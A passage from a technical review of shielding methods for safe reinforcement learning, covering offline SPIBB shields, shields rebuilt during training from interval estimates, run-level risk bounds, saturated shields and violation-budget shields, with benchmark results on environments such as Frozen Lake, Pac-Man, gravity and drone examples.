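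The method has two fallbacks for different problems. When the dataset has too few samples of an action, the new policy takes that action as often as the shielded baseline does. The κ rule applies when no action in a state meets θ, and it determines which actions the policy may take. Both can apply in the same state, in which case the shielded baseline distributes its choices over the actions that the κ rule allows. Copying the baseline then adds no evidence of safety, because the κ rule has already allowed actions above the threshold.

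SPIBB's reward guarantee requires a very large amount of data. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) derives tighter bounds, but these still require more than 10 million samples for every action in every state of a 100-state model, with a permitted loss of 0.1, a largest possible return of 1 and 90% confidence. In practice, researchers choose the minimum sample count by hand. Galesloot and colleagues use 3 or 7. For a model with 50 states and four actions, a minimum count of 3 in Laroche and colleagues' formula gives a permitted loss of more than 400 times the largest possible return, so the reward guarantee rules nothing out. The safety guarantee of Theorem 1 does not depend on this count.

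### Results on four benchmarks

The tests used four simulated environments:

- randomly generated decision processes with 50 states, five of them traps
- Wet Chicken, in which a boat earns more the closer it stays to the edge of a waterfall
- Frozen Lake, an 8 × 8 grid of slippery ice with holes
- a simplified Pac-Man in a 7 × 7 maze with two randomly moving ghosts, which has 117,649 states.

The baseline policies mixed a sensible rule with random moves. For each dataset size, the researchers generated a dataset, computed new policies from it and measured their expected reward in the true environment. They repeated this 1,000 times and reported the mean over all runs and over the worst ten (1%). They tested SPIBB and DUIPI, which lowers the estimated value of actions with uncertain outcomes, and ran each method with and without a shield.

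The shielded methods did better when data were scarce, especially in the worst runs. With large datasets, the difference mostly disappeared. It was clearest in Pac-Man, where the worst 1% of shielded runs scored higher than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On Frozen Lake, the shielded methods almost never produced a policy with a negative expected reward. With little data, they produced policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal, while the unshielded methods missed the goal and also took unsafe actions. In the random environments, even the shielded methods started slightly below zero, because many actions carried some risk of ending in a trap.

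These comparisons measure safety only through reward. In all four environments, only unsafe states gave negative rewards, so a policy with a negative average must sometimes reach one, but a policy with a positive average may reach them too, because rewards for success can outweigh occasional penalties. The results therefore support the claim that shielding helps, but they don't test whether the true risks stayed below θ. The shield also used knowledge of which transitions are possible, which standard SPIBB doesn't require, and some of the improvement may come from that.

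In some environments, the shielded baseline's reward fell as the dataset grew. As the intervals became narrower, more actions passed the fixed threshold θ, and the partly random baseline policy went back to using them. The researchers had chosen θ to work well with small datasets and kept it the same throughout. A threshold that makes up for wide intervals may be too lenient once the intervals are narrow.

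The paper lists the tolerance κ for Wet Chicken as 0.05 in one place and 0.5 in another, so the value used is uncertain. With κ at 0.5, the fallback would allow an action with a worst-case risk of 0.9 when the safest action had a risk of 0.4.

### What the designers must already know

The designers have to supply the unsafe states, the target states and the transition graph, because the method doesn't learn these from the dataset. The graph lists the states that each action can lead to, without the probabilities. If it leaves out a slip into a hole, the calculation gives that slip a probability of zero whatever the intervals are, and Theorem 1 no longer applies.

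Data alone cannot replace the graph because, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out, a transition that never occurred in a large sample may still be possible. Their alternative is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If the lower bounds on the observed transitions' probabilities add up to more than one minus this minimum, too little probability remains for another transition. For example, if an action has always led to the same state, the minimum is 0.05 and δ is 0.001, about 150 samples are enough to rule out any other outcome. The designers then need to know the minimum instead of the graph, and the shield would still miss a transition rarer than they assumed.

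The environment must also stay the same. Suilen, Parker and colleagues note that Hoeffding's inequality requires samples from a fixed distribution. If the drone's data come from calm weather and it later flies in wind, the intervals describe the wrong slip rates. More calm-weather data would only narrow the intervals around those wrong rates.

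## Rebuilding the shield while the agent learns

Galesloot and colleagues' program works from a fixed dataset, so an action with few samples keeps its wide interval. An agent that learns in the real environment can collect the missing samples. Brorholt and colleagues use these samples to improve the shield during training. Their shield starts with almost no information about the probabilities, and their program recomputes it as the agent gains experience. This is difficult because the shield also determines what experience the agent can gain.

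As in the offline method, the designers know the unsafe states and the transition graph. They have no simulator, so every accident in training is real. Brorholt and colleagues want a high reward, few accidents during training and a final policy that meets the safety limit. Limiting accidents conflicts with the other two aims, because the agent may have to try actions whose risk is still unknown to find a safer or more rewarding route.

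### The training loop

The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward of each action in each state and corrects one entry after every step. Training consists of episodes, each a run from the starting state until the task ends or time runs out. The loop is as follows:

1. The program estimates the transition probabilities from its counts, which are all zero at first, and computes a shield from the estimates.
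2. At each step, the agent takes the allowed action with the highest value in its table. With a probability of 5%, it takes a random action instead.
3. The program adds the observed transition to its counts and corrects the table.
4. After 1,000 episodes, the program returns to step 1.

In the standard settings, the threshold θ is 0.05, the horizon is 100 steps and the fallback's tolerance κ is 0.01.

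Pranger, Bloem and colleagues had already rebuilt a shield for traffic lights at regular intervals in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020). Their shield can override a junction's controller, for example to even out the queues, but each override incurs a penalty. They build the first shield as if all changes in traffic were equally likely, then re-estimate the probabilities from observed traffic. If an accident on a highway sends cars through side streets, the next shield accounts for the new traffic. Brorholt and colleagues apply the idea where a poor estimate can cause a crash, whereas at a junction it mostly delays drivers.

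### Three ways to estimate a probability

Brorholt and colleagues compare three estimators that Suilen and colleagues tested in 2022. The differences are easiest to see for an action that ends in either a crash or a safe landing and has crashed k times in N trials.

The first estimator gives a single number. It adds nine imaginary observations of each outcome to the real ones, so the estimated crash probability is (k + 9) ÷ (N + 18). For an untried action, the estimate is 0.5.

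The second puts a Hoeffding interval around that number, with the same overall guarantee as in the offline method.

The third, linearly updated intervals, starts with an interval from almost 0 to almost 1 and treats it as if it were worth between 5 and 10 trials. While the new data agree with the interval, the update uses the larger weight:

new lower bound = (10 × old lower bound + k) ÷ (10 + N),

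new upper bound = (10 × old upper bound + k) ÷ (10 + N).

If the observed frequencies fall outside the current intervals, the update uses the smaller weight, so the new data count for more. Both weights then grow by N.

The table applies the three estimators to an action that crashes in 1% of its trials. The results for the second estimator assume a model with 1,000 uncertain transitions.

| Trials | Crashes | Single estimate | Interval with guarantee | Linearly updated interval |
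|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.085 | 0 to 0.307 | 0.009 to 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.019 | 0 to 0.089 | 0.010 to 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.011 | 0 to 0.033 | 0.010 to 0.011 |

With θ = 0.05, a shield that uses the upper bound would allow this action after about 240 trials with linearly updated intervals, but only after about 3,500 with guaranteed intervals. The single estimate falls below 0.05 after about 200 trials.

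The linearly updated intervals are narrow because they come without the guarantee. Their width shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ N, but the sampling error only in proportion to 1 ÷ √N, so with enough data the error exceeds the interval's width. After 10,000 trials of an action with a true crash rate of 1%, the interval contains the true rate only about a third of the time. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) acknowledges that these intervals may miss the true model but describes them as sound in experiments. Both can be true because the misses are small when data are plentiful. In the example, the upper bound is too low about one time in six, and then usually by a small fraction of a percentage point.

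Brorholt and colleagues' printed formula for the guaranteed interval omits the square root in Hoeffding's radius. Suilen and colleagues include the root. Without it, the radius after 1,000 trials in the example would be 0.005 instead of 0.070, and the guarantee would fail. The omission is probably a misprint, because the guaranteed intervals in the experiments needed much more data than the other intervals, as they should with the root.

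Suilen and colleagues found that policies based on single estimates often did worse than the learned model predicted. In one test, a gambler started with 10 coins and could make six bets, each with a 20% chance of winning. The best policy is never to bet. With the interval methods, the program assumed the worst case and didn't bet. With single estimates, it made bad bets and needed almost 10,000 games to recover.

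Linearly updated intervals also adapt better to a changing environment. If 40 of the next 100 trials in the example end in a crash, the interval moves from 0.009–0.100 to about 0.20–0.25. This is still far below the new frequency of 0.40 because the first 100 trials count as much as the second 100. Suilen and colleagues therefore limit the weight of old data. If the old data counted as only 10 trials, the interval would move to about 0.37. They tested this on a chain of 30 states in which each action either moves the agent forward or sends it back to the start. Partway through, they swapped the probabilities so that the best action became the worst. Only the linearly updated intervals led to the best policy both before and after the swap. The researchers left the guaranteed intervals out of this test because the guarantee doesn't apply once the probabilities change. Brorholt and colleagues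 use the version without a limit, and their test environments don't change.

### Pessimistic and optimistic shields

A pessimistic shield, such as Galesloot and colleagues', computes each risk from the worst probabilities in the intervals, while an optimistic shield uses the best ones. In the table above, the pessimistic shield uses the upper bound and blocks the action until enough safe trials have accumulated, whereas the optimistic shield uses the lower bound and allows the action from the beginning.

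The pessimistic shield blocks an action until there is evidence that it is safe, whereas the optimistic one allows it until accidents show that it is dangerous. For the drone near the wall, flying fast has a 40% chance of a crash. With guaranteed intervals, the lower bound exceeds 0.05 after about 34 trials, about 14 of them crashes. With linearly updated intervals, a single crash in the first nine trials is enough. In practice the number of crashes may be higher, since the shield changes only at the next update and the drone can keep crashing until then.

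Suilen and colleagues use both assumptions. Their program explores with an optimistic policy, which favors actions that might turn out well, then delivers a pessimistic one. This is efficient, but they assume the program can sample the environment freely, and they don't count accidents during exploration. For future work, Brorholt and colleagues suggest a similar approach that starts with an optimistic shield to encourage exploration and tightens the safety limit as training proceeds.

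In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), Tappler, Pranger and colleagues had already switched assumptions in this way, for an agent that doesn't even know the transition graph. Their program records the agent's runs and builds a model from them by merging situations whose recorded futures are statistically alike. During training, the shield counts an untried action as leaving the agent as safe as it was, but after training it counts the same action as a violation. The shield allows an action if its probability of staying safe for two steps is at least 95% of the safest available action's. Unlike the relative rule from the Pac-Man experiments, this one permits a risk of up to 5% when a perfectly safe action exists.

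Tappler and colleagues tested the method on 24 slippery grid worlds with pits, in three layouts of eight sizes each. In the fourth-smallest version of a layout with pits close to the shortest route, the shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes and the unshielded ones after about twice as many. In the largest version of another layout, with walls to get around, the shielded agents reliably found a good policy after about 18,000 episodes, while the unshielded ones still had not after 30,000. In the smallest worlds of both layouts, and in all sizes of the third, the shield made hardly any difference. The first shield allowed every action, and the agents in the first layout at first fell into pits in almost every episode. Tappler and colleagues accept that an agent has to experience some violations before their method can prevent others.

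### How a pessimistic shield blocks its own data

A pessimistic shield avoids some of those early accidents, but it can't distinguish a dangerous action from an untried one, because both have a high upper bound. If the shield blocks an action because data are missing, the agent never takes it, so the data stay missing and the action stays blocked. Brorholt and colleagues found that this can keep the agent out of large parts of the environment, including safe ones.

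The effect probably begins with the first update. Before that, nearly every action has a worst-case risk close to 1, so the fallback allows them all, as it does in the offline method when a state has no data. Brorholt and colleagues describe the first shield as the most conservative. This is true of its estimates, but it may block very little during the first 1,000 episodes. It is certain to block an action only if the graph alone shows a safe alternative.

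At the first update, intervals narrow only for the actions that the agent happened to take often. Suppose one action has crashed in 80 of 1,000 trials and another in 1 of 30. Their observed crash rates are 8% and about 3%, but with linearly updated intervals the upper bounds are 0.089 and 0.275. Neither action meets θ = 0.05, so the fallback allows only the first. If the second action kept crashing in 3% of its trials, it would need about 130 trials in total before the fallback allowed it too, but the shield prevents the agent from running the remaining trials.

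The offline shield can rank actions wrongly in the same way, but here the agent could collect the missing data if something overrode the shield.

### One step in twenty without the shield

Brorholt and colleagues' remedy is in step 2 of the loop, where the agent draws its random actions from all the actions, including those the shield blocks. Tappler and colleagues' agent chooses its random actions only from the allowed ones, which works because their shield allows whatever the agent hasn't tried.

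The random steps correct the ranking slowly. With four actions to choose from, the agent has a 1.25% chance of trying a particular blocked action each time it visits a state. The second action in the example needs about 100 more trials, which would take about 8,000 visits.

The random moves also mean that the agent is not fully shielded during training. On average, one step in twenty ignores the shield, however accurate the model has become, and the threshold θ does not limit the risk on those steps. For example, an agent that walks along the edge of a pit for ten steps, with one move in four leading into it, has a 12% chance of stepping in through random moves alone.

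Crossroads, one of the five test environments, allows an estimate of the accident rate during training. At the start, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one on which 40.1% of episodes end in an unsafe state. With the standard settings, the final policy always takes the safe road and has no accidents. If the start offers only these two actions, random steps send the agent down the risky road in 2.5% of training episodes, so about 1% of all training episodes end in an unsafe state.

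Brorholt and colleagues compared this exploration with a version that draws random actions only from the allowed set. In the restricted version, the agent usually stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route. In some environments this didn't matter, because the first route was good enough. In two others, antlion and gravity, the agent missed better routes. In crossroads, the final policy was equally safe either way, so the accidents on the risky road didn't make it any safer. The comparison covers the reward and safety of the final policies, but not how many accidents the unrestricted exploration caused, which a designer would need to know to decide whether it is worthwhile.

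Some risk of this kind is hard to avoid. Bethell, Gerasimou and Calinescu (2025) also adjust a shield during training, and they write in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* that learning without prior knowledge of the environment unavoidably brings significant safety risks. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a stronger result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. It applies to any agent that is certain to approach the best possible behaviour in any environment that a computer could simulate. To rule out that something better exists, such an agent must keep trying everything. Every event it could bring about therefore either happens at some point or becomes permanently out of reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer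 destroy itself. The proof assumes that no course of action gives nearly the maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

This theorem applies to a single run without restarts. Brorholt and colleagues' agent restarts after each episode, so it can learn from its accidents. If an accident ended training permanently, an agent with a 1% risk of an accident per episode would have only a 5% chance of completing 300 episodes.

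Cohen and colleagues propose leaving the exploration to a mentor, such as a human who already knows the environment. Their agent hands over control more often when it expects to learn a lot, and less often as it learns. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor. However, its exploration is only as safe as the mentor's choices, and it may never discover a better route that the mentor wouldn't try. Brorholt and colleagues suggest a smaller change, directing the random steps towards rarely tried actions. This would produce the missing data sooner, but those actions are also the least understood.

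### Results in five environments

The experiments covered 21 combinations of settings, and Brorholt and colleagues ran each of them 100 times. Besides crossroads, there were four environments:

- aircraft, in which the agent's plane must keep its vertical distance from another plane that changes altitude at random (1,665 states)
- antlion, in which an ant has to get around a predator and tends to slip towards it, more so at close range (400 states)
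- sinkholes, with several goals of different value and holes to avoid (400 states)
- gravity, in which the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in, and can leave early through an exit (2,000 states).

They compared the adaptive shield with no shield and with a shield built from the true probabilities. Unless stated otherwise, the adaptive shield was pessimistic and used linearly updated intervals.

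In most environments, agents with the adaptive shield had about as many accidents during training as agents with the shield built from the true model. Agents without a shield generally had more, especially in crossroads and gravity. The remaining figures describe the policies at the end of training.

The shield made the largest difference in the gravity environment. Without one, 99.2% of episodes ended in the well. The agent received a strong penalty each time, but the rewards at the later checkpoints, which are the largest and the most dangerous to collect, outweighed it. With the shield built from the true model, 4.5% of episodes were unsafe, compared with about 4% with the adaptive shield. The adaptive shield was slightly safer because it was more restrictive, and the agent's average reward was 8.27 with it and 19.86 with the shield built from the true model.

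The effect was stronger with guaranteed intervals. In gravity, a pessimistic shield built from them led to no unsafe episodes and an average reward of −2.56, so the agent collected almost nothing. In antlion, however, they gave the safest policy, with 2.8% unsafe episodes compared with about 4.5% for the linearly updated intervals, and a higher reward.

Single estimates did badly in antlion, where the agent hardly ever left the area around the start. This is probably because the imaginary observations give untried actions middling risks that differ slightly from one action to the next, so with κ = 0.01 the fallback allows very few of them. With intervals, the untried actions all look equally bad, so the fallback allows them all.

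Brorholt and colleagues recorded how often the shield had to use the fallback. Until the first update, the pessimistic shields and those built from single estimates used it most of the time. The optimistic shields rarely used it, because they classified almost every action as safe. After one or two updates, most decisions met the threshold θ in every environment except aircraft, though guaranteed intervals sometimes remained too wide. The first update temporarily lowered the agent's reward in antlion, sinkholes and gravity, because the set of allowed actions changed so much that the agent had to relearn its task.

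The estimates as a whole also improved most at the first update and changed little afterwards. From then on the agent mainly followed a few routes and learned little about the rest. This is partly intended, since an accurate estimate of every dangerous transition would require many accidents.

In aircraft, the pessimistic shield didn't help. About 8.3% of episodes were unsafe with it, compared with 7.3% without any shield. The other plane moves at random, so its behaviour takes more data to learn than a fixed obstacle does, and the shield used the fallback for most of the training. Brorholt and colleagues attribute the result to the wrong ranking described above. The agent finds a mediocre route early and flies it often, which narrows that route's intervals. Less familiar routes then look more dangerous than they are, and the shield keeps the agent on the first one. An optimistic shield lets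 the agent keep trying other routes until it has evidence that they're unsafe. The random steps were supposed to solve this problem, but in aircraft they evidently didn't produce enough data.

### How often to update the shield

If early data can keep the agent on a bad route, delaying the first update should help by giving the agent more time to explore. The results for different update intervals partly support this. Each cell gives the average reward, with the share of unsafe episodes in brackets.

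| Episodes between updates | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94 (12.9%) | 14.99 (10.5%) | 14.89 (8.3%) | 14.81 (7.8%) | 14.72 (7.0%) |
| Antlion | −10.74 (9.7%) | −10.46 (11.0%) | 5.27 (4.5%) | 6.17 (3.7%) | 6.06 (4.0%) |
| Sinkholes | 78.71 (5.4%) | 84.78 (4.1%) | 57.05 (3.6%) | 54.40 (3.6%) | 57.93 (3.6%) |
| Gravity | −2.32 (0.0%) | 2.95 (1.9%) | 8.27 (3.9%) | 11.02 (3.5%) | 12.92 (8.2%) |

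In aircraft, the final policy grew steadily safer as updates became rarer, and with 2,000 episodes between updates it was about as safe as without a shield. In antlion, updating every 250 or 500 episodes sharply reduced the reward and roughly doubled the share of unsafe episodes. In gravity, frequent updates made the agent safe, but it earned little reward. In sinkholes, however, the agent earned the most with frequent updates. The goals there are far apart, and the result depends heavily on which one the agent finds first. In crossroads, the result was the same at every update frequency.

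Brorholt and colleagues conclude that no single update interval is best for all environments. Updating also takes the most computation of any part of the method, which is another reason to do it rarely. But if the first shield blocks as little as the arithmetic above suggests, a longer wait also means a longer period of nearly unprotected training. The table covers only the final policies, so it doesn't show what happens during that period.

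### How far the shield should look ahead

The horizon had little effect in antlion and sinkholes, and hardly any in aircraft, where episodes end after 20 steps. In the other two environments, it had a larger effect than any other setting.

| Horizon in steps | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
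| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 75 | 13.55 | 6.9% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% | 5.12 | 0.0% |

In gravity, lengthening the horizon gradually improved safety but reduced reward. Not knowing the probabilities appeared to worsen this trade-off. The shield built from the true model earned a reward of 19.86 with 4.5% unsafe episodes. The adaptive shield came close to that reward only with a horizon of 50 steps, where 13.2% of episodes were unsafe.

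In crossroads, the shield's effect changed abruptly with its horizon. The agent's one important decision is which road to take at the start, and it then follows that road for 100 steps. With a horizon of 75 or less, the shield allowed the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as without a shield. With a horizon of 100, it blocked that road and no episodes were unsafe. Once the agent is on the risky road, the shield can't help because no safer action is available.

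Brorholt and colleagues describe the risky road as having a chance of slipping into an unsafe state at each step, but that doesn't quite fit these results. If the chance were the same at every step, a total risk of 40.1% would mean about 0.5% per step. A horizon of 25 steps would then show a risk of about 12%, well above θ, and the shield would block the road. The results make more sense if most of the danger lies near the far end of the road. A designer who tested this shield with horizons of 6, 12, 25, 50 and 75 steps would find no difference and could easily conclude that the horizon doesn't matter.

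## Keeping the total risk of a run under a limit

The shields described so far limit the risk of single decisions, but small risks add up over a run. Scarbro and colleagues calculated how far they can add up under a fixed threshold θ, which they call λ. If the run starts in a state with an allowed action and never reaches a stuck state, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

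1 − (1 − θ)^n.

With θ = 0.01, this is about 10% for 10 steps and 63% for 100. To guarantee at most 5% over 100 steps, θ would have to be about 0.0005.

### From one step to a whole run

The bound holds because the risk of an action includes the probability of reaching an unsafe state at the next step. An allowed action therefore fails immediately with probability at most θ, so the run survives each step with probability at least 1 − θ.

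This argument uses only the next step, so the shield's horizon doesn't appear in the formula. A longer horizon may make a particular system safer, but it can't improve the guarantee for all systems. Scarbro and colleagues show this with an agent that can always stay safe but also has an action that fails with probability θ and otherwise changes nothing. The shield allows that action at any horizon, and an agent that takes it every time fails with exactly the probability in the formula.

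The assumption about stuck states is strong. Scarbro and colleagues prove that an agent can follow the shield at every step and still get stuck with a probability arbitrarily close to 1. Suppose θ is 0.05, and an action leads with probability 0.98 to a state where even the safest action has a risk of 0.051, and otherwise to a state with no risk. The shield allows this action because its risk is 0.98 × 0.051, just under 0.05. But 98% of the time, the agent then has no allowed action.

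If the system then falls back on the safest action, the actual risk can far exceed the bound. Suppose a shield looks 10 steps ahead and a one-way corridor ends in a certain crash after 12 steps. At the entrance, the crash is beyond the horizon, so the shield calculates a risk of zero and lets the agent in. A few steps later, every action has a risk of 1, so even the safest one leads to the crash. For 12 steps and θ = 0.01, the formula gives a bound of only 11%, although the agent is certain to crash once it enters.

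The fallback is less of a problem if the shield calculates risk without a horizon. The risk of the action that led to the stuck state then includes any accident that could follow, as long as the agent takes only the safest actions until it is out of danger. From one freely chosen action to the next, the probability of an accident is at most θ, so the formula still holds.

Scarbro and colleagues point out that a rule has no such bound if it only compares each action with the safest one, as the Pac-Man shield's rule does, because it has no fixed θ to put into the formula.

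Even where the bound holds, using it to limit the risk of a run is stricter than necessary. An agent that needs to take only one action with a 3% risk in 100 steps could keep its total risk at 3%. A shield with θ = 0.0005 would block that action because it has to account for an agent that takes such a risk at every step. The shield can distinguish between the two agents only if it tracks what has already happened.

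### Why no shield can be ideal

An ideal shield would keep the total risk within the limit whatever the agent tried to do, and would never interfere with an agent whose total risk was already within it. The original 2017 shield does both when the limit is zero. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield can do both, even with a perfect model and a full memory of the run.

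Their counterexample has only five states, and the version here makes the same argument with milder numbers. Suppose the wind carries a drone to the left or the right of a building, each with probability 0.5. On either side, the drone can take a safe route or a shortcut with a 10% risk of a crash. The risk limit for the whole flight is 5%. An agent that would take the shortcut on only one side, whether left or right, has a total risk of 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%, which is acceptable. An agent that would take it on both sides has a total risk of 10%.

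Suppose the drone is on the left and the agent chooses the shortcut. If the shield blocks the shortcut, it interferes with an agent that would have flown safely on the right. If the shield allows the shortcut, it must block the one on the right, or an agent that takes the shortcut on both sides will exceed the limit. But then it interferes with an agent that takes the shortcut only on the right. The shield can't distinguish these agents because it observes one flight at a time, and a single flight doesn't show what the agent would have done on the other side of the building.

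This problem doesn't arise when the limit is zero, because any action with a positive risk is then unacceptable wherever the agent is. The shield therefore doesn't need information about the other side.

### Shields that keep a record

Heck and colleagues offer several shields that meet only part of the ideal. Two of them, called optimistic and pessimistic, make opposite assumptions about the situations that the run didn't reach. Here, those names refer to the agent's behaviour, not to probability intervals.

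The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have taken the safest actions everywhere else. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken:

extra risk = the sum, over all steps so far, of (probability of getting to that step) × (risk of the choice − lowest risk available there).

The shield allows a choice as long as this total doesn't exceed the difference between the limit and the lowest risk possible at the start. For the drone, the difference is 0.05. The shortcut on the left adds 0.5 × (0.1 − 0) = 0.05, so the shield allows it. It also allows the shortcut on the right, by the same calculation, and an agent that takes both has a total risk of 10%. This shield never interferes with an acceptable agent, but it can't guarantee that the total risk stays within the limit.

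The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour everywhere else. When the drone is on the left, the shield assumes that it would have taken the shortcut on the right, which uses up the whole 5%, so it blocks the left shortcut. It blocks the right shortcut by the same reasoning. The total risk stays within the limit, but the drone can never take a shortcut. In the experiments, the pessimistic shield allowed no more than a shield that blocks every avoidable risk.

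Heck and colleagues describe a middle option between these two, which they call a saturated shield. It guarantees that the risk stays within the limit, and accepting any further policy would break that guarantee. One such shield allows the shortcut only on the left, and another only on the right. A third allows it on either side, but only if the agent takes it with a probability of at most one half. None is better in general, so someone has to choose among them.

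The paper proves that saturated shields always exist but gives no direct way to compute one. A program can approach one step by step. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of choices the agent has made or would have made if allowed. For each choice, it calculates the highest total risk any agent could reach if the shield also allowed that choice, and adds the choice only if this risk is within the limit. The order matters because allowing an unimportant risk early in the log can leave too little of the limit for a valuable one later.

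The program can also build the shield while the agent is running, by adding the choices from each episode after it ends. The shield then blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent tries it and may allow it from the next episode on. Updating during an episode would be unsafe. If the wind blew the drone left, the program would add the left shortcut and allow it at once, and if the wind blew it right, the program would do the same with the right shortcut. Each decision looks acceptable alone, but an agent that takes the shortcut on whichever side it is blown to has a total risk of 10%.

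Heck and colleagues tested these shields on the corridor, drone-delivery and power-management problems, where the relative rule had blocked every risk. The table shows results for an agent that optimized only for reward, at one of the three limits tested for each problem. "Share allowed" is the proportion of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged.

| Problem and limit | Risk without a shield | Share allowed, safest actions only | Shield built from a log: risk, share allowed | Same, without memory of the run: risk, share allowed |
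|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 0.1 | 0.125 | 2.0% | 0.100, 20.2% | 0, 2.0% |
| Power management, 0.05 | 0.479 | 77.1% | 0.050, 84.8% | 0.044, 84.4% |
| Drone, small map, 0.2 | 0.240 | 20.7% | 0.200, 65.6% | 0.054, 23.9% |
| Drone, large map, 0.2 | 0.912 | 16.0% | 0.200, 74.3% | 0, 16.0% |

The shields with memory allowed almost exactly as much risk as the limit permitted. On three of the four problems, a shield that used only the current state allowed far less. In power management, memory made little difference for this agent and was a drawback for a more cautious one. The cautious agent's total risk was 0.063 without a shield, so it needed no correction under a limit of 0.2. The memoryless shield did not intervene, but the shield with memory still blocked about 2% of the agent's choices because it has to learn about each sequence of events separately.

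The log doesn't have to be very large, since in most cases the shield came close to its final share of allowed choices after 40,000 construction steps. However, every calculation uses the exact transition probabilities, because Heck and colleagues assume a fully known environment. They leave learned models to future work.

### A budget that the agent divides

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combine a limit on the whole run with unknown probabilities. Their shield keeps a violation budget, which is the probability of failure that the agent may still use from the current point onwards. At the start of a run, the budget equals the limit. At each step, the agent chooses an action and also assigns a new budget to every state the action may lead to. The shield accepts the choice if two conditions hold:

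- no state receives a budget below the lowest risk possible from there
- the average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the states, is at most the current budget.

Suppose the current budget is 0.05. An action leads with probability 0.9 to a state with a minimum risk of 0 and with probability 0.1 to a state with a minimum risk of 0.3. The action needs a budget of at least 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. This is below 0.05, so the shield allows it. The agent can divide the remaining 0.02 between the two states in different ways.

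| Where the spare 0.02 goes | Budget after the good outcome | Budget after the bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All to the good outcome | 0.022 | 0.30 |
| All to the bad outcome | 0 | 0.50 |
| The same increase for both | 0.02 | 0.32 |

After the bad outcome, the agent has a budget of at least 0.3, which is enough for the safest action. The shield included this risk when it allowed the first action. A memoryless shield with θ = 0.05 would also allow the first action, but after the bad outcome the risk of every action would be above the threshold, and the shield would need a fallback.

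Because the budget never drops below the lowest possible risk, the agent can always take the safest action and never gets stuck. An unsafe state has a risk of 1, so any run that reaches an unsafe state must have a budget of 1 at that point. The average budget over all possible runs never rises, so if it starts at 0.05, at most 5% of runs can reach a budget of 1, and therefore at most 5% can reach an unsafe state.

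The budget also limits the repeated gambling that the relative rule permits. In the example with two optional gambles, the safest course had a total risk of 0.1, one gamble raised it to 0.19, and two raised it to 0.271. A limit of 0.2 allows the first gamble. That gamble fails with probability 0.1, which leaves a risk of at most (0.2 − 0.1) ÷ 0.9 = 0.111 for the runs that survive it. Taking the second gamble would make the remaining risk 0.19, so the agent can't always take it. It can take the second gamble with a probability of about 12% and the safe action otherwise, because the average risk of that mixture is 0.111.

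The limit applies to each run separately, so an agent that trains for 1,000 runs with a limit of 0.05 may still have about 50 accidents. The method also works only if a run's total risk can stay below the limit, which rules out a drone that flies forever.

### Budgets when the probabilities are uncertain

When probabilities are given as intervals, the shield calculates the average budget with the worst probabilities the intervals permit. In the example, if the bad outcome's probability is only known to be between 0.05 and 0.15, the action needs 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045, which still fits into the budget of 0.05. If the upper bound were 0.2, the action would need 0.06, and the shield would not let the agent take it every time. If a risk-free action were also available, the agent could still take the risky one up to 83% of the time. The minimum risk of 0.3 must also be a worst-case figure, so wide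 intervals increase both factors in the budget an action needs.

As with the shield for fixed datasets, the true risk stays within the limit if all the intervals contain the true probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues set the confidence that they all do at 95% in their experiments. The guarantee covers whole runs under every policy the shield accepts, during and after training, whereas Theorem 1 of Galesloot and colleagues covers only single actions.

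Uncertainty in the model can push the lowest worst-case risk at the start of a run above the limit. There is then no valid initial budget, and the designers must collect more data or accept a higher limit. This is equivalent to a stuck state, except that the designers discover it before the agent acts.

When the learning algorithm proposes a choice that the budget doesn't cover, the program falls back on a safe choice calculated in advance. The budget always covers this safe choice, so the guarantee still holds.

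### How the shield can be both safe and optimal

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield accepts only safe policies and that an agent using it can reproduce any safe policy. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the shields in that result use only what the agent does on the path it actually takes. The budget shield also requires the agent to specify in advance how it will divide the permitted risk among the possible outcomes.

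In the flight around the building, the budget is 0.05 before the wind sends the drone left or right. To take the shortcut only on the left, the agent assigns a budget of 0.1 to the left and 0 to the right, which averages 0.05. To take it only on the right, the agent does the reverse. Taking it on both sides would require 0.1 for each, which averages 0.1, so the shield rejects that assignment. Once the drone is on the left, the shield uses the assigned budget to determine whether the shortcut is acceptable. The agent thus provides the information that was missing in the counterexample.

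A saturated shield divides the risk the same way for every agent, while the budget shield lets each agent choose its own division. However, only agents that assign budgets can use the budget shield directly, whereas Heck and colleagues' shields can correct any existing agent.

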